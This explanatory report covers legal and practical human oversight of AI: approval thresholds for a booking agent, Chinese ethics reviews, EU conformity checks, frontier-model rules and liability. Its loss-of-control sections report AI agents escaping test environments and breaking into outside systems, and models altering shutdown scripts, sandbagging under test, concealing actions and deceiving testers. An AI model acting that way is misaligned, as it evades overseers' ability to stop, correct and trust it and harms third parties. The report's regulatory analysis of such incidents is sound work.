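Some of these classifications are debatable. A flight search is free, but it can reveal information that nobody can take back, for example if the destination is a small town whose only large employer is a company the chain secretly wants to buy. For a few employees, even searches may therefore need a stricter tier. Arguably, the office manager should also let the agent approve small claims, such as €4 for a coffee. The reason to keep approval with the manager is that the manager may know whether the expense was for work, and the agent usually does not.

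### How many times a day the agent asks

The agent performs 165 actions on this day. If it had to ask before each one, the office manager would get a request about every three minutes over an eight-hour day.

If the first four kinds of action need no approval, 33 remain. The office manager makes six of those decisions personally, and the agent asks for approval on the other 27. If standing permissions cover seven of the eight hotel bookings and nine of the ten e-mails, the agent asks only 11 times, about one expensive hotel, one unusual e-mail, six tickets and three changes. With the six reserved decisions, the office manager then has 17 things to decide.

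Someone with half an hour a day to review an agent's requests could spend 11 seconds on each of 165 requests, or about 1 minute 45 seconds on each of 17 decisions. Eleven seconds is enough to read a price, but hardly enough to notice that a train leaves from a different station.

### Do frequent requests train people to click yes?

Critics of approval steps argue that frequent requests soon stop working as a check, because users get used to agreeing. If the agent makes 165 requests a day and is right 99% of the time, the office manager who reviews 3,300 requests in a month should refuse only 33 of them. Refusing also takes more work than agreeing, because somebody then has to find another train. Extra effort discouraged corrections in the data-labelling experiment described earlier.

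Supporters of frequent approval can reply that even a tired user will sometimes notice a ticket for €6,000, and that a request at least slows the agent down. They are right about gross errors, but a spending limit catches those more reliably. Frequent requests also give the developer a record of the user's consent to everything, which is a worse reason to make them. Green's complaint about oversight rules applies here, because 165 clicks a day make it easy to blame the office manager for the agent's mistake.

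Limits set in advance are the best safeguard where the possible harm is a loss of money, because the company can calculate the worst case. With a limit of €2,000 a day for refundable rooms, the agent cannot spend more than that on them before somebody reads the daily summary. Limits work less well for harm that can't be measured in money, such as an insulting e-mail to a supplier. They also need to be reviewed when circumstances change. If hotels in Lyon cost €250 during the fair and the limit is €180, the agent has to send every booking back to the office manager, who may be tempted to raise the limit permanently.

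The table considers both whether an act can be reversed and how much harm it could do. Asking only before irreversible acts would still produce too many requests, because e-mails cannot be unsent and most are harmless. It would also miss reversible mistakes that nobody notices until the deadline for reversing them has passed. A company could reasonably let the agent buy train tickets for less than €40 without asking, because the possible harm is small.

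Approval works even better if the agent presents a complete plan. It could show the whole journey to Lyon, with every traveller's arrival time, the total price and the cancellation terms, instead of asking about each ticket. The office manager can then review one decision rather than many small steps. If the six tickets belong to two journeys, the number of requests falls from 11 to seven. The approval should cover only that plan, so the agent has to ask again if a train is full or the price rises.

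The agent should never be the only source of the facts in a request to its user. An agent that has mixed up two dates will describe the wrong ticket as the right one. The screen should take the date, station, price and recipient directly from the order that the seller will receive.

Checking a sample afterwards covers actions that nobody approved individually. In the example, the standing permissions allow 16 hotel bookings and e-mails a day, or about 320 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose the office manager checks 30 of them at random. If 16 of the 320 are wrong, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one mistake. If only six are wrong, the chance is about 45%. A monthly sample will therefore usually reveal a common fault but may easily miss a rare one, and it comes too late to stop an individual e-mail. It is most useful for deciding whether to continue a standing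 permission. The company can extend the permission after several clean months, and should return to individual approvals when the supplier changes the model.

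## Checks before development and release

Some laws require evidence, before an AI system is used, that people will be able to control it. China requires checks before development and before release. The EU requires checks on high-risk systems before sale. The United States has no general check at either stage, although some products, such as medical devices, need federal approval.

### Ethics review in China

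The AI Ethics Measures took effect when the ten departments issued them, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) dates to 20 March. The industry ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health, so they can apply to a company long before it has a product.

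In China, an organisation that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. This requirement comes from the Ministry of Science and Technology's general ethics rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), to which China's Measures on AI ethics review refer. A company without a suitable committee can send a project that needs review to an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the Measures in full, but they are narrower than its commentary, which suggests that every company developing AI needs a committee.

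The project leader submits a plan that covers the algorithm, data sources, test methods, funding and expected users. The leader also submits a signed promise to follow the ethics rules and an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies.

At least five members must attend the committee's meeting, and they must come from different fields, such as AI technology, ethics and law. Outside experts may advise but not vote. Two members are enough to review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or a minor change to an approved plan. If either has doubts, the case goes to the full procedure. In a public emergency, the committee generally has 72 hours to complete its review.

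The committee normally has 30 calendar days after accepting an application to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes, but it can extend this period for complex cases. A changed project gets another review, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the Measures. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the body that made the decision.

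Two of the six review criteria directly concern human control. Under the controllability criterion, reviewers consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system. They also check that the system can cope with extreme situations and that the applicant has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

Suppose software assigns orders to food couriers. A dispatcher might control it by switching to manual assignment, guide it by capping each courier's hours, and intervene by moving one order to another courier. The criterion leaves unclear whether the courier is also a "user". If only the dispatcher counts, the software could meet the criterion even though the courier has no control over an impossible route. A separate criterion on fairness does cover "algorithmic exploitation".

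To assess traceability, reviewers check whether logs contain enough information on data, algorithms, models and systems at every stage. The event logs that the EU AI Act requires start once a system is working, but the Chinese criterion also covers development, so a reviewer could ask which data the company used to train the third version of the courier software.

After approval, the project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must generally review the project again within 12 months. The committee can suspend or end the work.

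### A second review for listed work

Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

After the committee's first approval, the company applies to its local authority, or to a national ministry if it is a centrally owned state enterprise. The authority appoints an expert group, which has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. For listed projects, follow-up reviews are generally no more than six months apart.

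The list does not define "highly autonomous". It probably covers software that changes an insulin dose by itself, but not software that suggests a dose to a nurse. A company that wants to avoid the expert review therefore has a reason to describe its product as only giving advice. The list triggers an extra procedure, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European standards office in China, warns against reading it as a formal classification like the EU's.

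The second review may not be required if the work already needs registration, filing or approval under other AI rules and that process includes a check of ethics compliance. This exception probably matters most for public chatbots, since they can influence opinion and already need a filing.

### Filing and security assessments

China's rules on recommendation algorithms require providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms and a self-assessment with the internet regulator. They have ten working days after the service starts, so they don't have to file before release. The generative AI measures add a security assessment for services with the same kind of influence, and in practice companies complete it before they open a chatbot to the public. This assessment is mostly about training data and illegal content, so a chatbot could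 do well in it while giving users little control over what it does.

Rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. Customer service bots and work assistants are outside them. Latham & Watkins list the events that require a safety assessment and a report to the provincial internet regulator:

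- the launch of the service, or the addition of human-like features to an existing one;
- new technology that significantly changes the service;
- one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- risks to national security or the public interest.

A small companion app therefore needs an assessment before launch and another when it reaches the user threshold. The second may come early, because an app with 300,000 registered users reaches the threshold if a third of them use it every month. The assessment covers training data, the protection of children and elderly people, and how the provider recognises and responds to users in extreme distress. Provincial officials review the reports in writing once a year. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment before listing it.

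These rules also give users a simple form of control by requiring apps to let them leave easily, for example with a button or a spoken command. The app may not keep talking to hold them back. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even where a violation has harmed people's life or health. A ban on new registrations or removal from the app stores would cost a popular app far more.

### The EU route to market

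A company in the EU needs no permission under the AI Act to start developing a high-risk system. Before it sells the system, it has to complete several steps, which for the start-up with the CV screener look like this:

1. Risk management. The start-up identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them, tests the screener against measures it chose beforehand, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats this for as long as the screener is in use.
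2. Quality management. It writes down how it controls design, testing, data and incident reports, and who is responsible for each.
3. Technical file. It documents the design, training data and test results, and assesses which oversight measures the screener needs under Article 14. It has to keep the file for ten years.
4. Conformity assessment. Somebody checks the screener and the quality system against the Act.
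5. Declaration and registration. The start-up signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the screener in an EU database.

A start-up that makes hiring tools does the assessment in the fourth step itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, without an outside assessor, for all the listed uses except biometrics. A provider of biometric systems can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

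Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI must follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If that law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they may do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Self-assessment isn't yet practical because the European standards on oversight and logging are unfinished.

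The Digital Omnibus reduced the paperwork for smaller companies but did not change the underlying requirements. These companies may use a simplified form for the technical file. The Commission still has to create the form, and notified bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality system.

Another change makes outside scrutiny harder. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk duties must still register it, but no longer has to summarize its reasons in the public entry. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning, while journalists and rejected applicants see only which exemption the provider claims.

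### The United States

Colorado's 2024 Act came closest to a general American check by requiring impact assessments and risk management programmes, but the ADMT Act dropped both requirements, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. California's privacy regulations still require some businesses to carry out risk assessments.

Under the old Colorado law, a deployer could also cite a programme consistent with NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework as evidence of reasonable care. The framework is voluntary and groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends documented procedures for human oversight and a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't match its intended use. These recommendations overlap considerably with the EU's requirements, but nobody has to confirm that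 a company has followed them. Goodwin expects many businesses to keep using such frameworks anyway to manage their legal risks.

### A ventilator controller in China and the EU

Suppose a start-up wants to build a controller for hospital ventilators. The controller would read the patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide and adjust the pressure, oxygen level and breathing rate by itself. A nurse could see the changes but would not be asked to approve them.

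In China, the start-up needs an ethics review because the work may endanger life and health. The committee reviews a plan because the controller has not been built yet. It should ask whether a doctor can set limits that the software may not exceed, whether a nurse can reject a single change, and how the ventilator will keep running if the nurse switches the controller off. It can refuse the project if the answers are poor or, even if the engineering is sound, if the scientific and social value does not justify the risk.

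The controller is almost certainly on the list for expert review. The experts mainly check the committee's reasoning, so they too rely on the start-up's promises. Follow-up reviews, held at least every six months, are the first chance to compare those promises with a prototype. The controller needs separate approval from China's medical device regulator before hospitals can buy it.

In the EU, the start-up can begin building the controller at once, but device law requires an ethics review before the start-up tests it on patients. Before the controller is sold, a notified body assesses it under device law and, from 2 August 2028, also under the AI Act. One integrated assessment will cover both laws, according to *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices.

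The notified body reviews a finished product. It can examine the training data, demand further tests and, if other evidence is not enough, inspect the model itself. If it finds, for example, that the controller sharply raises the oxygen level whenever the sensor slips off a patient's finger, it can refuse the certificate the start-up needs to sell the product. If the fault lies in the training data, the start-up must retrain the model before applying again. But the notified body cannot refuse a safe and effective controller merely because it thinks hospitals should not automate this work.

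| | Chinese ethics committee | Chinese expert group | EU notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before development | After the committee's first approval | Before sale |
| Evidence | Plans, data sources, risk assessment | The committee's opinion and the project papers | Product, technical file, quality system, data |
| Power | Reject, suspend or end the project | Advise the committee, which decides on that basis | Refuse the certificate |
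| Time limit | 30 days, extendable | 30 days | None in the AI Act |

An early refusal comes before the start-up has spent much, but it is a judgement about intentions. The notified body has far better evidence, but by the time of its review the start-up may have spent several years and most of its money, and will fight hard for the certificate.

The EU side of this comparison may change before 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, but the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would still make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee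 has largely kept that proposal. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people as well as the AI Act does. In those cases, it can limit the Act's duties, including those in Article 14. The European Union's exemption for systems already on the market will also cover later units of an unchanged controller if the start-up lawfully sells the first one before August 2028.

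### How much the checks are worth

Critics of the EU approach object most to self-assessment. The company that profits from a CV screener also decides whether recruiters can supervise it properly, at the point when it most wants to start selling. Defenders reply that there are too few qualified assessors to check every hiring and credit tool, and that inspectors can later demand the company's records and impose fines. Requiring companies to record their tests before sale also makes it harder to fabricate them after an accident.

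The duties have not started, so there is no evidence from practice yet. Experience elsewhere gives the critics some support. Hospitals were already using the sepsis model described earlier on patients, and it took outside researchers to measure how poorly it performed. But outside assessors can also miss problems. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's procedures and documents, but PIP hid the silicone from it. An assessor of an AI system should therefore ask to watch a test with planted errors, like those described earlier.

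The main concern with the Chinese committees is their independence. The company appoints the members and provides their offices and budget, and an engineer who votes against a colleague's project still has to work with that colleague. The Measures require "effective measures" to protect the committee's independence but do not specify them. Service centres are somewhat more independent, although they work on commission from the organisations they review. A centre may not carry out both the first and the second review of the same project. The expert group is the better safeguard because the authorities appoint it, but it reviews only listed work.

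A review committee can be independent of the company without being independent of the state. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an American research centre's translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as partly a check that technology does not undermine the Communist Party-led social order. A committee could therefore reject a project even if it gives users plenty of control.

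It is too early to know how often committees refuse anything. In May the industry ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces, whose tasks still include refining local rules, helping organisations set up committees and exploring how to build service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The Measures contain no penalties and rely on those in other laws.

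Companies mostly complain about delay. The two reviews of a listed Chinese project can take up to 60 days, not counting extensions or the time to prepare the paperwork. That is a small part of the time it takes to develop a ventilator controller, but a serious obstacle for a team that changes its product every month. The simplified procedure helps with minor changes, but a change that significantly alters the risk of a listed project restarts both reviews, which seems right for software that keeps patients alive.

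Delay may be a bigger problem in Europe. In its statement on the Omnibus deal, Team-NB expected authorities to start approving notified bodies for the AI Act in early 2027 at the earliest. That leaves about a year and a half to approve them and assess all the AI devices that need it, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks. The Omnibus eases this by letting notified bodies that already assess devices check AI systems too, provided authorities have already examined their independence and competence on certain points. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), new device rules also set time limits for assessments, except under contracts signed before 25 February 2027, but notified bodies doubt they have the staff to meet these limits. A ventilator start-up that plans to launch in late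 2028 should therefore look for a notified body well before its controller is finished.

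## Control of the most capable models

The ventilator start-up has to convince a notified body because it wants to sell a product, but the most capable general-purpose models can cause concern long before anyone sells them. A recruiter who overrides a hiring tool's score may be careless or short of time, but the tool accepts the new result. A very capable model might instead act against its developer's intentions and get around attempts to correct it, for example by hiding what it is doing. The developer's engineers would then need a way to control the model, and a better interface for users such as the recruiter would not give them one.

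The laws on what regulators call loss of control bind only a few large developers. They differ on how much harm has to occur and on whether they cover models that only their developer can use.

### How the legal texts define it

The AI Act regulates "systemic risk" but doesn't define loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk in terms of a model's high-impact capabilities and harm that can spread at scale. The Act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control as one example of such a risk. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to a change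 of goals.

California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. It counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

China's first AI safety framework, from 2024, described a future AI that might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds more ordinary behaviour, writing that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions.

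If a model ignores a shutdown command in a laboratory and harms nobody, the incident fits the Code's definition and the Chinese description. Under California law, it would matter only as a sign that something far worse could happen.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a risk the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them fail, and protect them against theft and attack. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks of developing, releasing and using the models, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

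A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code writes a framework setting out which risks it would accept and what it will do as a model approaches those limits. It must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sends the AI Office a report on each model. If it judges a model's risks unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using it. A company that stays outside the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them, according to the amended text in Eduverse.

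The company itself decides which risks are acceptable, so the objection to self-assessment of hiring tools also applies here, and the stakes are higher. But the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it, whereas the maker of a CV-screening tool normally shows its documentation to an authority only on request.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

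- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition concerns AI systems and lists deaths, damage and violations of rights. A break-in that an agent carries out without destroying anything fits this definition poorly.

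### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also make the provider switch off logs of the inspectors' activity, presumably so the provider cannot prepare the model for their tests. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation after a check of their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Providers have at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. The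 Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. A market ban would do little about a model that is already misbehaving in its developer's own data centre. The regulation gives the ban only as an example, so the Commission could try a different order, but nobody has tested how far that power goes. Withdrawal is also a weak remedy for a model that anyone can download, because the copies remain in use. TC260 likewise warns that developers of open models cannot repair every copy.

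The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

### California and New York

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese journal Internet Law Review, points out that the count includes later retraining. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model.

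All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

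California's rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models and regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) contrasts California's passage on internal use with EU rules, which do not mention the subject. The public learns less than the state, because a company must publish a report on an individual model only when it makes that model available to others.

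New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so it also applies to large developers, requires them to publish frameworks, and covers internal use of their models. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new office in the state's financial regulator, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, much of both laws could cease to apply.

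### China's principle and its missing duty

One of the five principles of Framework 3.0 is to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It proposes a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to achieve this. President Xi Jinping used nearly the same words about human control in a speech in July, according to The Straits Times.

The framework also summarises incidents the industry has reported. Besides the altered shutdown scripts mentioned earlier, it describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to get better scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. Doubt about the tests is more awkward for regulators, since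 the EU and both states rely heavily on developers' tests.

The framework is voluntary, so none of this binds developers. No Chinese rule in force appears to require developers of very capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, as Article 55 does. The Agent Opinions are government policy without penalties, although the Straits Times writes that they "require" developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. A Chinese diplomat said in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

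Chinese developers still have some binding duties. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's ethics review also starts before release and covers whether people can control a system, though it was not written for this particular danger. Chinese models can pose this danger too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

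| | Developers covered | Models used only inside the company | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Disputed | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| California | Frontier developers, above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Covered | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
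| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers, on a definition close to California's | Covered | 72 hours |
| China | No special category | Ethics review may apply | Under general rules on AI services and cybersecurity |

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

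OpenAI staff had chances to intervene. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet, and that after another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The company later wrote that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Since the monitoring worked at least in part and staff could apparently have stopped the test, a law that required only monitoring and the ability to stop a test would not have prevented the breach.

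OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not report an episode in May in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that episode in September. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv suspects that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. The definition is vague enough to allow that reading, which leaves the regulator to learn about near misses from outsiders.

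In California, even the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Each of these conditions could be disputed. SB 53 clearly covers the unreleased model, whereas the main doubt in the EU is whether the law covers it.

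The Commission's inquiry began with documents that both companies supplied voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

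Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Several provisions favour the companies. Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.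 The Digital Omnibus did not close this gap, since the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) still applies the Act to those "placing on the market" general-purpose models.

Zhang argues that the Act has a structural flaw because its drafters had finished models in mind. The Hugging Face case fits this argument because the incident happened during internal tests, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for much of the activity.

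The argument against the exemption starts with Article 55, which lists "development" among the sources of the risks that providers must assess. The word would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The Code likewise requires precautions throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, and the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties concern the development stage, according to LexisNexis. On this view, a company that already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU must also control the risks of its laboratory work. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials may take this view and treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

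A company's own use of a model can also arguably count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. Pistillo develops this reading in detail. He also considers the separate exception for scientific research narrow, because it covers only models that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose. EU chemicals law, which he uses as a comparison, requires "controlled conditions" for scientific research, and an experiment that breaks into other people's computers hardly meets that requirement.

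This reading is of limited help to the Commission. A company's own use of a model must take place "in the Union" to count, and both companies are American. Pistillo himself says the Act does not cover testing done before any internal deployment. The Commission would therefore have to show that staff were already using the model for ordinary work, or rely on a different model.

The companies probably have the better argument about a model that its developer was only testing and had no plans to release. The Commission's position is stronger where a model already on the EU market took part. OpenAI says that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so its market status at the time could matter a great deal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may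 not be. OpenAI could also object that the break-in took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. The Commission might answer that poor risk assessment is a continuing failure.

One practical reason to exempt tests is that a developer that fears a fine may test less realistically. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what its models could really do. But Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market. It would be strange to require dangerous tests while leaving their containment entirely to the company. Legislators could keep the exemption for research and add a short provision requiring developers to isolate high-risk tests, stop them after an escape and report the escape.

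### Companies that build on these models

The start-up that builds a CV screener on a rented model has duties that depend on what its product does. Article 55 does not bind it unless it modifies the model so heavily that it becomes a model provider itself. SB 53 does not bind it because it has used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training.

The rules can still affect the start-up. If the Commission restricts or withdraws the model, the screener may stop working, even though the start-up has done nothing wrong. A supplier that signed the Code may also need the start-up's help to learn about incidents, since a customer is often the first to see an agent do something strange.

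The start-up can also check the sales team's promises against the frameworks and model reports that California requires its supplier to publish. In the EU, it can complain to the AI Office if it believes its supplier is breaking the model rules. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the start-up give its views before closing them.

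## Who pays when oversight fails

A company whose human oversight fails may have to pay a fine, compensation or both. A regulator can impose a fine even if the breach harmed nobody, and the money goes to the state. Compensation goes to the injured person, who has to prove a loss and usually either a product defect or somebody's fault. The EU AI Act provides for fines for inadequate oversight but gives nobody a right to compensation, so injured people have to claim it under other laws.

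### Maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, including oversight | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities | None; the duties start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | European Commission | Inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic; no fine |
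| GDPR, including Article 22 | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher | Data protection authorities | Fines in Italy and Germany |
| Colorado ADMT Act | $20,000 per violation | State attorney general | None; the Act applies from January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Apparently none |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, for serious violations | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Large fines for misuse of data, but apparently none for poor human review |

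The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited uses. In China, ministry rules on particular technologies allow much smaller fines than the personal information law does. The rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

Privacy regulators have imposed the fines most closely related to human oversight. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because couriers could not get a person to review automated decisions about them. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained its automated rejections of credit card applications.

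The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two amounts. The Digital Omnibus extended this cap to "small mid-cap" companies, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. These companies are too large to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for poor oversight falls from €15 million to €3 million.

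Colorado's limit is low for a single violation, but penalties can add up because the state's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately. If the supermarket chain sent no explanation to 4,000 rejected applicants, the theoretical maximum would be $80 million. The 60-day period for fixing violations makes that unlikely.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the injured person can't prove fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. If an update substantially modifies older software, the modified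 version can fall under the new rules.

The directive lets people claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. Elena, whose application the screener rejected because of a career break, therefore has no claim under it. She would have to use anti-discrimination law or claim damages from the chain under the GDPR, which makes the chain liable for a breach that harmed her unless it proves it was in no way responsible.

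A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, foreseeable misuse and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. For example, if a hospital's dosing software often confuses pounds with kilograms, its maker cannot avoid liability by writing "a doctor must check every dose" in the manual.

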